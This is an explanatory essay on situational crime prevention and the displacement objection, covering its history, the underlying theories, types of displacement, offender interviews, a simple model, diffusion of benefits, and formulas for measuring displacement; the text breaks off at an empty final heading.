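# Situational crime prevention and the displacement objection

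## What is situational crime prevention?

Situational crime prevention aims to reduce crime by changing the settings in which people offend, rather than by reforming offenders or frightening them with punishment. Researchers in the British government developed it in the 1970s. Shops, transport companies, car makers and police forces now use it, often without knowing the name. The standard objection is that people who are prevented from offending in one way will look for another.

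The steering column lock is a typical measure. It locks the steering wheel when the key is out, so a thief who breaks in and starts the engine cannot drive away. In 1963 West Germany made these locks compulsory on all cars, old and new. Car theft fell at once, although nobody had reformed car thieves or lengthened their sentences. The fall lasted. In *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, Webb (1994) traced the benefit of the locks over decades in Germany, Britain and the United States.

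The usual definition of situational crime prevention comes from Ronald Clarke, the English criminologist who did most to build the approach. In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1997) defined it as measures that reduce opportunities for crime and have three features. They target "highly specific forms of crime". They manage, design or alter the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. They make the crime harder and riskier, or less rewarding and less excusable, in the judgment of a wide range of offenders.

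The "specific" crimes that situational prevention targets are much narrower than "burglary". Clarke cites a study of one British city in which burglars after cash and jewellery mostly walked to older houses near the centre, while burglars after televisions and video recorders drove out to newer suburbs. The drivers needed to park close enough to load the car but not so close that anyone would notice. Better security at the point of entry made sense against the burglars on foot. For the suburbs, the researchers suggested giving residents a clearer view of the parking places and roads.

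The "environment" also includes more than physical surroundings. When New Jersey's telephone service began showing people the caller's number, obscene and annoying calls fell by about a quarter without any physical barrier. The clause about offenders' judgment matters because a measure that offenders don't notice may not deter them. Clarke's earlier definition from 1983, reprinted in Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher*, already included risks "as perceived" by offenders. Rewards and excuses were added later.

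Clarke assumed that situational prevention applies to every kind of crime, including carefully planned offences and those committed out of hatred or rage. He reasoned that even determined offenders take some account of risk and difficulty. Evidence from steering locks alone cannot establish a claim this broad.

### Where the approach came from

In the 1960s and early 1970s the Home Office Research Unit, the British government's criminological research department, studied whether institutions could reform young offenders. The results were discouraging, but the researchers kept finding that a boy's conduct inside an institution depended more on the institution than on the boy.

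Probation hostels were small residential homes to which courts sent young offenders for up to a year. Sinclair (1971), in *Hostels for Probationers*, used records on 4,449 boys to compare hostels under different wardens. The proportion of boys who left because they had run away or committed an offence was 13.5 per cent under one warden and 78.5 per cent under another. Differences in the boys admitted did not explain the gap, nor did the age range, the area or the policy of the local court.

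With one exception, the differences between wardens disappeared once the boys had left. Similarly, 35 per cent of boys from troubled families were reconvicted in the hostel year, against 41 per cent of the other boys, but after three years the figure was about 70 per cent for both groups. Sinclair concluded that the boys' surroundings had mattered all along, since they had now returned to their old ones, though a sceptic could say that the hostels had only postponed the offences.

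Studies of absconding suggested the same. Laycock (1977), in *Absconding from Borstals*, summarised work by Clarke and a colleague, D. N. Martin, on approved schools, which were residential schools for young offenders. Across the schools for older boys, the share who ran away ranged from 10 to 75 per cent, and a battery of personality tests did not distinguish the runaways from the other boys. Laycock then followed 1,072 young men sent to borstals, the custodial institutions for offenders aged 15 to 21. Her three personality tests did not distinguish the absconders either. Clarke and Martin did find differences in background. Absconders had usually run away before and had appeared in court younger and more often.

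This is good evidence that settings matter, but weaker evidence that *opportunity* matters. Sinclair's most successful wardens combined strict discipline with warmth, and warmth has little in common with measures that block opportunities, such as steering locks. Looking back in 2012, Clarke conceded that a study of runaways from institutions would hardly convince anyone about crime in general.

The research unit made the wider argument anyway. *Crime As Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976) combined two studies of ordinary offences. One dealt with steering locks, and the other found that vandals on double-deck buses did most damage where the crew could not easily see them, above all at the front of the upper deck. The work was poorly received, and one reviewer compared the idea to playing with one's toes and predicted that "it won't catch on".

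### Two theories of the criminal event

Most criminology at the time tried to explain why some people become criminals. Clarke objected that this doesn't explain the crime itself, since a motivated person still needs something to steal and a moment when nobody is looking. Two theories offered that explanation, and *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022), guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, still bases the approach on them.

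Between 1960 and 1975 the official American robbery rate rose by 263 per cent and the burglary rate by 200 per cent, although many of the social conditions that people blamed for crime had improved. Cohen and Felson (1979) proposed routine activity theory to explain this in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*. They argued that crime could rise without more criminals, or worse ones. A predatory crime requires a likely offender and a suitable target to be in the same place at the same time, without a capable guardian present. A guardian is anyone whose presence would discourage the offence, such as a police officer, a neighbour or a shop assistant.

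Changes in daily life had brought willing offenders into contact with unguarded targets more often. More people lived alone and more women went out to work, so more houses stood empty during the day. Televisions and other electrical goods had become light enough to carry off. A burglar no more inclined to steal than before would therefore find more opportunities. By the same logic, removing the target or adding a guardian prevents the crime, even if the number of willing burglars stays the same.

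The rational choice perspective, which Clarke developed with his long-time co-author Derek Cornish in the 1980s, describes how offenders make decisions. It borrows from economics the idea that people offend because they expect to gain something, such as money, status, sex or excitement. It accepts that their decisions may be hasty and badly informed, and assumes only that effort, risk and reward have some influence on them. Interviews with burglars suggested that avoiding risk and effort strongly influenced which houses they picked.

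Cornish and Clarke also distinguished two kinds of decision. A person decides over months or years whether to take up burglary, continue or stop. A burglar decides much more quickly whether to enter a particular house, based on what is in front of them, such as a car in the drive, a dog or an open window. Situational measures work mainly on the quicker decision. Marcus Felson, one of the two founders of routine activity theory, described the link between the theories this way: "People make choices, but they cannot choose the choices available to them."

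### From 12 techniques to 25

Clarke's first list, in 1992, had 12 techniques in three groups, which raised the effort of crime, raised its risks or reduced its rewards. By 1997 practitioners were applying the approach to tax evasion, drink-driving and theft by employees. People who think of themselves as honest commit these offences, and they usually have an excuse ready. Clarke and Ross Homel therefore added a fourth group of techniques, which remove excuses, bringing the list to 16.

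The next expansion followed a challenge from the psychologist Richard Wortley, who argued that crowding, noise, frustration or the urging of friends can give people a motive to offend, so a setting can provide more than the opportunity. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, accepted part of this argument. They added a fifth group, for reducing provocations, and expanded the list to 25 techniques, five in each group. The examples below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a one-page chart for police.

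| Group | One of its five techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden the target | Anti-robbery screens |
| Increase the risks | Reduce anonymity | Identity cards for taxi drivers |
| Reduce the rewards | Deny benefits | Tags that spill ink on stolen clothes |
| Reduce provocations | Avoid disputes | Separate enclosures for rival football fans |
| Remove excuses | Assist compliance | Litter bins |

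Cornish and Clarke kept their starting assumption that the offender arrives ready to offend. In their view, provocations matter most in harsh places that people cannot leave, such as prisons, and much less in ordinary life. This fits a little awkwardly with the history of the approach, since much of its founding evidence came from approved schools and borstals, which were places of that kind. Still, assuming a ready offender is right for a severe test of the approach, because someone who already wants to commit the crime has the most reason to try again elsewhere.

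### How it differs from punishment

The threat of punishment works only on people who believe they will be caught and convicted. A situational measure acts before the offence, so it can work against someone the police have never heard of and will never catch. A steering lock does not depend on what the thief believes about the courts, but some measures still work through perceived risk. A camera or a guard, for example, puts off a thief who thinks somebody is watching. The criminologist Maurice Cusson called this "situational deterrence". The approach does not change the severity of the penalty. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40* reports that offenders in interviews worry more about getting caught than about what happens afterwards, which is reasonable because being careful can reduce the chance of capture but does little to reduce the sentence. Sinclair had seen a hint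 that severity matters less in the hostels, where severe sentences for runaways did not seem to deter running away.

### The displacement objection

Clarke reports criticism of situational crime prevention from across the political spectrum. Some conservatives complained that it ignores guilt and burdens law-abiding people, writers on the left that it ignores inequality, and liberals that it treats symptoms while unemployment and bad schools continue to produce offenders. Someone could accept all these criticisms and still use situational measures. The displacement objection is more threatening because, if it is right, the measures achieve little or nothing.

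Displacement is offending that moves to another place, time, target, method, type of crime or offender because a measure blocked the original opportunity. People have worried about it since the approach began. Clarke (1980), in *Situational crime prevention*, described the common belief that physical measures merely suppress an impulse, which will come out on another occasion "and perhaps in even more harmful form".

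The displacement objection reflects a disagreement about what causes crime. If easy opportunities produce crimes that would not otherwise have happened, removing the opportunities prevents those crimes. If opportunity only affects when and where a determined person offends, removing it just moves the crimes. Early evidence gave some support to both views. Car theft fell when Germany put steering locks on every car, but when England required them only on new cars, thieves turned to older ones.

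The question is how much of the crime that a measure blocks happens anyway in another form, and what determines that amount. For ordinary crime, a measure can be worthwhile even with moderate displacement. If locks prevent 100 car thefts but 30 reappear as thefts of other cars, there are still 70 fewer thefts, and the locks were probably worth fitting.

The same question arises for attempts to deny people the computing power behind advanced AI, dangerous biological materials, or technology that can copy itself, but the answer can be very different. Some of these restraints are meant to prevent an irreversible act that a single defector, an actor who breaks a restraint that others have agreed to keep, might be able to commit. Such a restraint would fail if it turned away 99 defectors but the hundredth found another route, even though the same result would be excellent for a measure against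 car theft.

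## Why would a blocked offender go elsewhere, or give up?

A burglar who needs money for heroin tonight still needs it if the first house has a good lock, and he can try another house on the street. People who expect displacement think most crime works this way. Criminologists call this the hydraulic view because it treats crime like water under pressure, which escapes through another hole when somebody plugs the first.

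Some who hold this view attribute the pressure to offend to personality, others to poverty, unemployment or bad schooling. Both groups advise treating the cause. Barnes (1995), in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, cites a 1976 article by Thomas Reppetto, which brought the word "displacement" into criminology, for this argument. If displacement is inevitable, programmes that change offenders or society would achieve more, although they are harder to run and cost more.

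Some evidence supports the hydraulic view. Most persistent offenders do not specialise, and many travel. Someone who already shoplifts, burgles houses and steals cars has little to learn before switching to another of these crimes when one becomes harder.

Barnes nevertheless had trouble finding a criminologist who held the view in full. Academic critics of situational prevention mostly complained that it crowded out social programmes, and its defenders had taken to stating the displacement objection themselves to answer it. Some practitioners did use the objection as a reason not to bother with problem places.

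### Six types of displacement

Reppetto distinguished five types of displacement, and Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth in 1990. The pickpocket examples below come from *Mythbuster*, a briefing by the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN).

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time | A pickpocket waits for the police patrol to end |
| Spatial | The place | The pickpocket leaves the train station for a busy bus station |
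| Target | The victim or object | After a campaign at the universities, the pickpocket robs pensioners instead of students |
| Tactical | The method | The pickpocket starts to distract victims instead of looking for inattentive ones |
| Offence | The type of crime | The pickpocket takes up shoplifting |
| Perpetrator | The offender | A new drug dealer takes over the customers of one the police have arrested |

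Barr and Pease added perpetrator displacement, in which new offenders take the place of those who stop, but not everyone accepts it as a form of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls it "replacement" and uses "displacement" only for changes that offenders make to keep offending. The distinction is sensible for studying how offenders make decisions, but it makes no difference to people living on a street where one drug dealer replaces another.

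The types can also combine. Hesseling (1994) points out in *Displacement* that a burglar may move to another neighbourhood, work at another time of day and use a new way in. Barnes reports the criminologist Thomas Gabor's suggestion that offenders first try the same crime in a new place, then a new method or target, and only then a different kind of crime. The order makes sense, because a burglar can use all his skills three streets away but almost none of them in cheque fraud.

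Barr and Pease also distinguished benign displacement, which leaves total harm lower than before the measure, from malign displacement, which leaves it higher. If burglars turn to shoplifting, most people would call the result benign. An example of malign displacement comes from the New York subway, where Clarke records that some robbers attacked token clerks' booths with petrol fires after the authorities bullet-proofed them.

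Who bears the harm also matters. Barr and Pease counted it as a gain if crime moved from places with a lot of it to places with little. Private security can have the opposite effect, because richer households buy it first and may divert burglars to poorer ones. Tilley, in *Situational measures and mechanisms*, argues that public programmes aimed at poor, heavily burgled areas would push any displaced crime towards richer households.

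So a measure can be worth having even if every blocked offender commits another crime instead. Defenders of situational prevention can fall back on this argument, but most make the stronger claim that many blocked offenders don't go on to commit another crime.

### When is another crime worth the trouble?

Tilley, a British criminologist, proposes a thought experiment in which every lock, alarm and guard disappears. Almost everyone agrees that crime would increase, so they can't also believe that the volume of crime is fixed. The experiment doesn't show as well that one more lock reduces crime, because removing all security exposes every target at once, whereas a lock on one door leaves the neighbours' doors as they were. An alarm could move every burglary to the house next door, and removing all security would still increase crime.

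Opportunity can also tempt people who had no plan to offend. Tilley cites experiments from the 1920s in which large numbers of schoolchildren cheated in tests, and lied about it afterwards, when given the chance. There is no reason to think that the same children would have cheated at something else if a teacher had watched them more closely.

For people who do have a plan, the usual reply to the hydraulic view is that displacement depends on what else is available. Clarke and Weisburd (1994) argue in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that offenders will switch to the extent that other crimes bring roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort. Clarke thinks few offenders are so driven that they must keep up a certain level of crime whatever the risk or effort.

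It is often unclear whether another crime would bring the same benefits. Cornish and Clarke introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" in 1987 for the features of an offence, such as skill, risk, speed and reward, that make it attractive to some people and not to others. In the United States in the mid-1980s, for example, thieves who stripped cars for parts preferred European models with good audio equipment, joyriders preferred powerful American cars, and thieves who meant to resell the whole car took expensive luxury models. If some of the powerful American cars had better locks, joyriders might steal the others instead, but they would be unlikely to switch to luxury saloons.

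Properties of this kind can also show that an apparent case of displacement is something else. Passengers on the London Underground used to cheat ticket machines by wrapping foil round a 10 pence coin so that it passed for 50 pence. Soon after engineers modified the machines to stop this, fake £1 coins appeared, and officials assumed that the same people had switched. Clarke and his colleagues doubted this, because making a fake £1 coin required metalworking equipment and the new fakes turned up at different stations from the foil-wrapped coins. The researchers concluded that the £1 fakes might have appeared anyway.

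Some blocked offenders give up because no other target or method would satisfy them. Many of the men who made obscene telephone calls in New Jersey seem to have been calling particular women they knew. When caller display reached their area, they had no reason to start ringing strangers in another part of the state. Clarke gives a similar explanation for the fall in British suicides after domestic gas lost its toxicity. Moral limits also restrict what offenders will do instead. Clarke observes that many people would take small items from an employer, but very few of them would mug an old woman.

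Offenders' limited knowledge also restricts displacement. The criminologist John Eck proposed in 1993 that offenders become less likely to take an opportunity the further it lies from what they know, and called this familiarity decay. A burglar knows the streets around home, work and the places in between. Elsewhere he does not know which houses are empty in the afternoon or where the alleys lead, so he faces more effort and uncertainty for the same reward. Barnes extends the idea from places to types of crime, suggesting that each forced change takes offenders further from what they do well and makes the next change less likely. After enough changes, a person might stop offending altogether. Barnes offers this as a hope and has no data on anyone who stopped in this way.

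The idea that crime is tied to particular places leads to a similar conclusion. David Weisburd and Cody Telep point out that a few street segments have a great deal of crime year after year, while most have little or none. This suggests that something about those streets encourages crime, and a quiet street round the corner usually lacks it. At a busy railway station, for example, many thefts happen because thieves pass through with everyone else, and a thief who finds nothing to steal there will probably continue his journey. The argument is weaker for places that offenders visit on purpose, such as a street with shops that cash cheques. There may be few equally good streets, but people who have already travelled to rob somebody may well do so again.

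### What burglars said

In a 1984 study, Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed 128 people in prison for burgling houses. Nearly half said they had always been able to complete their burglaries. Of the others, according to Hesseling, 43 per cent said they committed the crime elsewhere, 41 per cent said they gave up, and 16 per cent said it depended on the circumstances. Some of those who gave up took the failure as a sign of bad luck and went home for the day.

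The well-known 43 per cent figure rests on about 30 people. Bennett and Wright also counted burglars as displaced only if they would normally commit another offence on the same day. A burglar who broke into another house two days later would count as having given up. Gabor criticised the same-day limit as too narrow, and it probably makes displacement look rarer than it was.

A similar Dutch study found that burglars were more persistent. Of those who had failed to break into a house, 72 per cent said they had chosen another target. When asked what they would do if they could not complete a burglary, only 4 per cent said they would stop altogether.

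Heroin users ought to be the best case for the hydraulic view, since they seem to need a certain sum every day. Hesseling describes a study of 89 drug users in Amsterdam that found otherwise. Their consumption varied, and so did their inclination to commit crimes to pay for it. Another study followed 30 active burglars who were addicted. A neighbour at the window or a dog in the yard sometimes sent them to another house. Just as often they dropped the burglary and borrowed money, sold something they owned or went shoplifting. (The shoplifting is of course displacement too, though of a benign kind.)

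In the Dutch city of Groningen, researchers asked 62 addicts how they reacted to crime prevention and sorted them into seven groups. Three of the groups, containing half the people, were inclined to displace their crimes. The group with long criminal careers and many prison terms was likely to become more aggressive when blocked.

Most of these people were in prison, addicted or both. They had more reason to persist than a teenager who tries car doors on the way home, so their answers probably overstate how often offenders in general would switch. Barnes also cautions that people's answers to hypothetical interview questions may be a poor guide to what they do when they are actually blocked.

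### A simple model

The interviews do show that offenders differ. Tilley explains that if people vary in how much they value a crime, a measure will stop those who found it only just worth committing. Some arithmetic shows how this variation determines the displacement share, the fraction of blocked crimes that offenders go on to commit in some other way.

Suppose that 100 offenders each value a crime at 6 units. Each also has a best lawful alternative, such as a day's work or an evening at home, and the values of these alternatives are spread evenly between 0 and 6. All of the offenders prefer the crime while it is available. Now a measure blocks it completely, and the best remaining crime is worth 3. The 50 offenders whose lawful alternative is worth less than 3 switch to that crime, and the other 50 stop offending.

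In general, a fraction *s*/6 of the offenders switch to a substitute worth *s*. If each original crime did one unit of harm, displacement is malign only if each substitute crime does more than 6/*s* units.

| Value of the substitute | Offenders who switch | Offenders who stop | Displacement is malign if each substitute crime does more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 83 | 6 times the original harm |
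| 3 | 50 | 50 | 2 times the original harm |
| 5 | 83 | 17 | 1.2 times the original harm |

The burglars in Bennett and Wright's study who gave a definite answer split almost evenly. That would fit a substitute worth about 3, though this figure is not a literal estimate.

Displacement depends only on the best substitute still open to offenders. If they can choose between crimes worth 5 and 3, 83 of them take the one worth 5. If that crime is blocked too, 50 take the one worth 3. A measure that leaves one good substitute open therefore achieves little, even if it closes many poor ones.

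The hydraulic view is an extreme case of the model, in which no offender has a lawful alternative worth anything, so all 100 switch to any substitute with a positive value. At the other extreme, there is no substitute and all 100 stop offending. This is close to how Clarke and Weisburd read routine activity theory, in which fewer targets mean fewer crimes.

In the cases in between, the number of offenders who switch depends on their lawful alternatives as much as on the substitute. Suppose those alternatives are worth only 0 to 2. A substitute worth 3 is still half as good as the blocked crime, but now all 100 offenders take it. A measure that halves crime among casual offenders can therefore leave it unchanged among desperate ones.

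The values in the model are fixed, but real offenders learn, so a new kind of crime worth 2 to a beginner may be worth 4 to the same person a year later. Barnes warns that a measure which forces only small changes may just add to what offenders know how to do. This seems to have happened with steering column locks in Britain, where thieves who were still stealing older cars without the locks had time to work out how to beat them and could teach beginners. In Germany every car had a lock, so beginners had no working thieves to learn from. Clarke offers this as one possible reason why the fall in German car theft lasted, along with the possibility that German locks were better. Tilley calls this slower process adaptation and distinguishes it from displacement, which concerns particular crimes at a particular place and time. A measure that still works despite any displacement can fail ten years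 later because offenders have adapted.

The model also treats offenders as individuals, but organised groups have more money, knowledge and contacts, and more to lose by stopping. EUCPN gives the example of human traffickers, who may respond to a blocked route by moving to another region or country. A search that would be far too much trouble for one person can be worthwhile for a group that will use the new route hundreds of times.

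Finally, the model has the same 100 people throughout. In reality, an arrested drug dealer's customers may attract somebody who was not dealing before. Security can also reduce the number of newcomers. Tilley and colleagues conjecture that better protection of homes and cars has kept some young people from committing the easy early crimes that start a criminal career. Bank burglary, however, has become so difficult that young criminals no longer consider it, and some of them rob convenience stores. Barnes would call this displacement across generations. Clarke and his colleague Pat Mayhew disagree, because nobody ever prevented these particular people from burgling a bank.

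### Diffusion of benefits

Crime sometimes falls by more than it would if every blocked offender stopped, because offenders rarely know exactly what a measure covers. Clarke and Weisburd called this diffusion of benefits, meaning a fall in offending beyond the places, targets, people or times that a measure covers. Other researchers had already described it under names such as the "halo effect" and the "free rider effect". Clarke and Weisburd identified two mechanisms behind it.

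One explanation, called deterrence, is that offenders overestimate how far the risk of getting caught has spread. A bus company in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deck buses and dummy cameras on another three. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had taken one of the camera buses round the local schools, and there had been publicity about children caught on camera. The children seem to have concluded that most buses had cameras, or at least could not tell which ones did. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a similar result at a university where a new camera overlooked three of four car parks. Thefts and vandalism fell from 138 the year before to 65 the year after, and they fell just as much in the car park that the camera did not cover.

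The other mechanism is discouragement: offenders conclude that the crime is no longer worth the effort, even if the risk has not changed. On one British housing estate, burglars often broke in to empty the coin-operated gas and electricity meters. As one of several measures, the authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell across the estate. Burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of coins in any given home. After London post offices installed screens to protect counter staff, there were fewer robberies of customers and of staff who were not behind the screens.

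Clarke and Weisburd collected these examples from studies that had not set out to measure diffusion. Some of the falls in crime may have had other causes. The bus and car park cases are more persuasive than most because protected and unprotected targets were side by side, but even there crime might have been falling anyway.

Diffusion by deterrence also depends on offenders mistakenly thinking that a measure reaches further than it does, and they can learn otherwise. In 1965 New York more than doubled its transit police and put officers on every subway train and in every station between eight in the evening and four in the morning. Hesseling reports that robberies dropped sharply by day as well as by night, although people had expected robbers to switch to the daytime. After about eight months robberies began to rise again, much faster during the hours when the extra officers were off duty.

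## How is displacement measured?

Crime rises and falls for many reasons, so thefts may increase next to a newly protected car park even though no thief has moved there. To detect displacement, researchers have to estimate how much crime there would have been without the measure. The standard method is to compare three areas before and after the measure begins.

### Three areas, before and after

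The treated area is where the measure operates. The buffer area is the untreated zone around it, where researchers look for displacement or diffusion. The control area is a similar place that the measure should not affect. Researchers use the change in crime there to estimate what would have happened without the measure.

The criminologist Rob Guerette gives the usual criteria for choosing a buffer in a guide for the COPS Office, the part of the US Justice Department that supports community policing. Researchers should have a reason to expect offenders to go to the buffer, and no other police project should be under way there. The buffer should also be in proportion to the treated area. If it is too small, displaced crime may occur outside it, and if it is too large, a few extra crimes will be hard to detect among the many that happen there anyway. Guerette suggests trying more than one size.

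The buffer can be a set of separate sites rather than a ring of streets. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Be alert to unexpected benefits*, a chapter from a manual by Clarke and John Eck, uses the example of thefts from cars in central Charlotte, North Carolina. If police act against thefts in one group of car parks, the buffer should include the neighbouring car parks. It should also include one further away on the same railway line, because earlier analysis linked the line to the thefts. The control car parks should be well away from the line.

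The same design can detect other kinds of displacement. For example, if a city gates the alleys behind houses to keep burglars from the back doors, researchers can use burglaries through the front as the "buffer".

### Two formulas

In 2003 two British researchers, Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson, introduced the weighted displacement quotient in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*. Let T, B and C stand for the number of crimes in the treated, buffer and control areas, with 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after. The formula is:

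Quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀)

The first bracket is the change in buffer crime relative to control crime. The second is the same change for the treated area.

Suppose crimes in the treated area fall from 200 to 120, crimes in the buffer rise from 150 to 160, and the control area has 1,000 crimes in both periods. The first bracket is 0.160 − 0.150 = 0.010, and the second is 0.120 − 0.200 = −0.080. The quotient is −0.125, which means displacement to the buffer offset an eighth of the reduction in the treated area.

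A quotient between 0 and −1 indicates that displacement cancelled part of the gain, and a quotient below −1 indicates that displacement outweighed the gain. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits. A quotient above 1 means that crime fell by more in the buffer than in the treated area.

The quotient is a proportion, so it does not give the number of crimes prevented. For that, Clarke and Eck's manual has a second formula, the total net effect, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* sets out as follows, in the same notation:

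Total net effect = (T₀ × C₁/C₀ − T₁) + (B₀ × C₁/C₀ − B₁)

Each bracket is the number of crimes expected if crime in the area had changed at the same rate as in the control area, minus the number that occurred. In the example, the treated area had 200 − 120 = 80 fewer crimes than expected and the buffer had 10 more, so the measure prevented a net 70 crimes. The total net effect also equals the number of crimes prevented in the treated area multiplied by one plus the quotient, or 80 × 0.875.

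Both results depend heavily on the control area. In the table, the counts for the treated and buffer areas stay the same, and only the number of crimes in the control area afterwards changes.

| Control crimes afterwards | Prevented in the treated area | Prevented in the buffer | Quotient | Total net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 60 | −25 | −0.42 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 80 | −10 | −0.125 | 70 |
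| 1,100 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 105 |

An increase of 10 crimes in the buffer looks like substantial displacement if crime was falling everywhere, but like slight diffusion of benefits if crime was rising everywhere, because crime in the buffer would otherwise have risen by 15.

A control area that is too close to the treated area can produce a false result. Suppose each area has 200 crimes and 40 move from the treated area to the control area. The measure has prevented no crimes, but the treated area now has 160 and the control area has 240. The first bracket of the formula then gives 240 − 160 = 80 crimes prevented. Diffusion into the control area causes the opposite error. Crime falls there too, so it looks as if the treated area would have improved without the measure.

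Bowers and Johnson hold that researchers can attribute displacement to a measure only if crime fell in the treated area. The rule also has an arithmetical basis, because dividing by a very small fall inflates the quotient. If the treated area in the example had gone from 200 crimes to 198, the same 10 extra crimes in the buffer would give a quotient of −5, which looks like severe displacement but means very little.

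Neither formula allows for chance. If crimes happen independently of each other, two yearly counts of about 150 will typically differ by about 18 even when nothing has changed. The fall of 80 in the treated area is much too large to be chance, but the rise of 10 in the buffer could easily be. The rise would have to reach about 35 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and a rise that large would mean that nearly half of the 80 prevented crimes had moved next door. A study can therefore provide strong evidence that a measure worked where it was applied but very little evidence about displacement.

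Guerette applies both formulas to a project in a poor neighbourhood in Lancashire, England, where the police combined enforcement with better lighting, fencing and work with young people. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The total net effect was about 131 crimes prevented. Guerette gives the quotient as 0.411, but his figures produce 0.26. Either number indicates diffusion, though the fall in the buffer is small enough that it could be due to chance.

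### How displaced crime escapes notice

Chance was a serious problem in the Minneapolis Hot Spots Experiment. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd chose 110 small clusters of addresses that produced many emergency calls about crime, and randomly assigned half of them two or three times the usual police patrols. Crime calls fell by 19 per cent in the places with extra patrols and 6 per cent in the others. Patrol officers, many of whom resented being told where to go, said crime was "just moving around the corner".

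Weisburd and Green tried to find out whether the officers were right, and described the difficulties in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* (1995). They drew a two-block buffer around each hot spot where calls had fallen significantly. At one hot spot, calls fell by 49, but the buffer around it had 1,116 calls in a year. If all 49 had moved into the buffer, its total would have risen by about 4 per cent, and chance could easily cause a change of that size.

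Displacement and diffusion can also offset each other. In the worked example, 30 of the 80 blocked crimes might have moved into the buffer while diffusion prevented 20 others there, and the net rise would still be 10. The offset doesn't change the total net effect, but it matters to anyone studying how blocked offenders behave. Weisburd and Green worried that studies of hot spots are biased towards finding no displacement.

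A larger buffer doesn't solve the problem. Barr and Pease, whose argument Clarke quotes, pointed out that some displaced crime will probably fall outside the places and types of crime that any study covers. If researchers widen the study to catch it, the same number of displaced crimes becomes a smaller share of the total, until the displacement disappears "into the realm of measurement error". Optimists can then assume that no crime moved to the places nobody examined, while pessimists assume that it did. Barr and Pease doubted that any study, however large, would settle the matter.

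Some displaced crime never appears in the figures. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the examples of offenders who move to another police force's area, where researchers cannot get the data, or switch to shoplifting, which shops seldom report, or to internet fraud, which is hard to detect.

Researchers have also examined some kinds of displacement much more often than others. In a review of 102 evaluations of situational measures, Guerette and Bowers counted 572 examinations of displacement or diffusion. Nearly half (272) concerned place, while only 80 (14 per cent) concerned a shift to other targets, 49 a change of method, and 31 (5 per cent) a shift in time. This neglect is hard to justify, since a burglar who finds a lock on one house may well try the unlocked one beside it, inside the treated area. A count of all burglaries in that area would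 include the second burglary but would not identify it as displacement.

Short follow-ups are another weakness. Most evaluations stop within two years of the start of a measure, according to the COPS Office guide, and Clarke notes that some last less than one. Displacement can take time to appear. In a 2004 study of alley gates, Bowers and colleagues found that burglars began to use the front of the houses more often, but not immediately. Burglary still fell substantially overall. A one-year study would miss slower adaptation, like that of the British thieves who learned to defeat steering locks.

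The formulas also count every crime equally. If a measure prevents 50 burglaries but causes 20 armed robberies, a simple count shows 30 fewer crimes, although many people would say the neighbourhood was worse off. Guerette therefore advises police to assess the severity of displaced crime and the harm to victims, as well as the number of crimes displaced.

These problems make the quotient a poor estimate of the displacement share. A quotient of −0.125 would mean a displacement share of one eighth only if every displaced crime stayed in the buffer, was of a type the researchers counted, happened before the study ended, and was not offset by diffusion. If any of these conditions fails, the true share is likely to be higher.

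### Following the offenders

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking offenders what they did next, but they rarely have. As of 2014, only two evaluations of displacement seem to have included interviews with offenders. In one, Roger Matthews studied street prostitution in Finsbury Park, London, after the police and council acted against it. Clarke quotes his conclusion that within about a year most of the women had given up prostitution or "moved back home or elsewhere", though "elsewhere" could include another red-light district. The interviews helped to explain why so many stopped by showing that many had never been strongly committed to the work.

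Researchers can also follow people through police records. Mazeika (2014), in *General and Specific Displacement Effects of Police Crackdowns*, objected that almost every study of local police crackdowns had looked for displacement only in a small buffer, typically two blocks wide. He studied a 2011 crackdown in Washington, D.C., and followed 475 robbers, 231 connected with the targeted places and 244 with comparison places, so he could look for their later offences anywhere in the city. Robbery fell in the targeted places, and he found no evidence that offences or offenders had moved, within two blocks or beyond.

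This is better evidence against distant displacement than finding no displaced crime in a buffer zone. But Mazeika could only trace offences that the police had linked to a known person. A robber who became harder to catch after moving to an area where the police didn't know them would look like one who had stopped.

### Why random assignment is not enough

Random assignment is the usual way to get a fair control group. If a coin toss decides which hot spots receive extra patrols, the patrolled and unpatrolled hot spots should be alike on average. But the streets next to a hot spot are not chosen at random. They are often in busy, high-crime neighbourhoods, so neither an ordinary street nor an unpatrolled hot spot is a fair control for them.

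A better comparison uses a fourth area, the buffer around an unpatrolled hot spot. Mazeika compared buffers this way, although the Washington crackdown was not randomised. This comparison can still go wrong when hot spots are close together. If each hot spot has a 50 per cent chance of extra patrols, a street next to one hot spot has a 50 per cent chance of being near a patrolled one, but a street next to four has a chance of about 94 per cent. Streets exposed to displacement will therefore tend to be in the middle of the worst areas, so a difference in crime may reflect the neighbourhood instead of the patrols. Researchers can correct for this by calculating each street's chance of exposure.

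In Minneapolis, nine of the 20 buffers that Weisburd and Green examined overlapped to some degree. The experiment's hot spots were more than a block apart so that patrols in one would not affect another. Requiring two clear blocks around every hot spot would have left far fewer to study and made it harder to tell whether the patrols worked at all. Weisburd and Green had also selected only the hot spots where calls fell significantly, 13 patrolled and seven unpatrolled, so they were no longer comparing the full randomly assigned groups. They concluded that measuring displacement properly would require experiments designed for that purpose.

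### Seeing displacement where there is none

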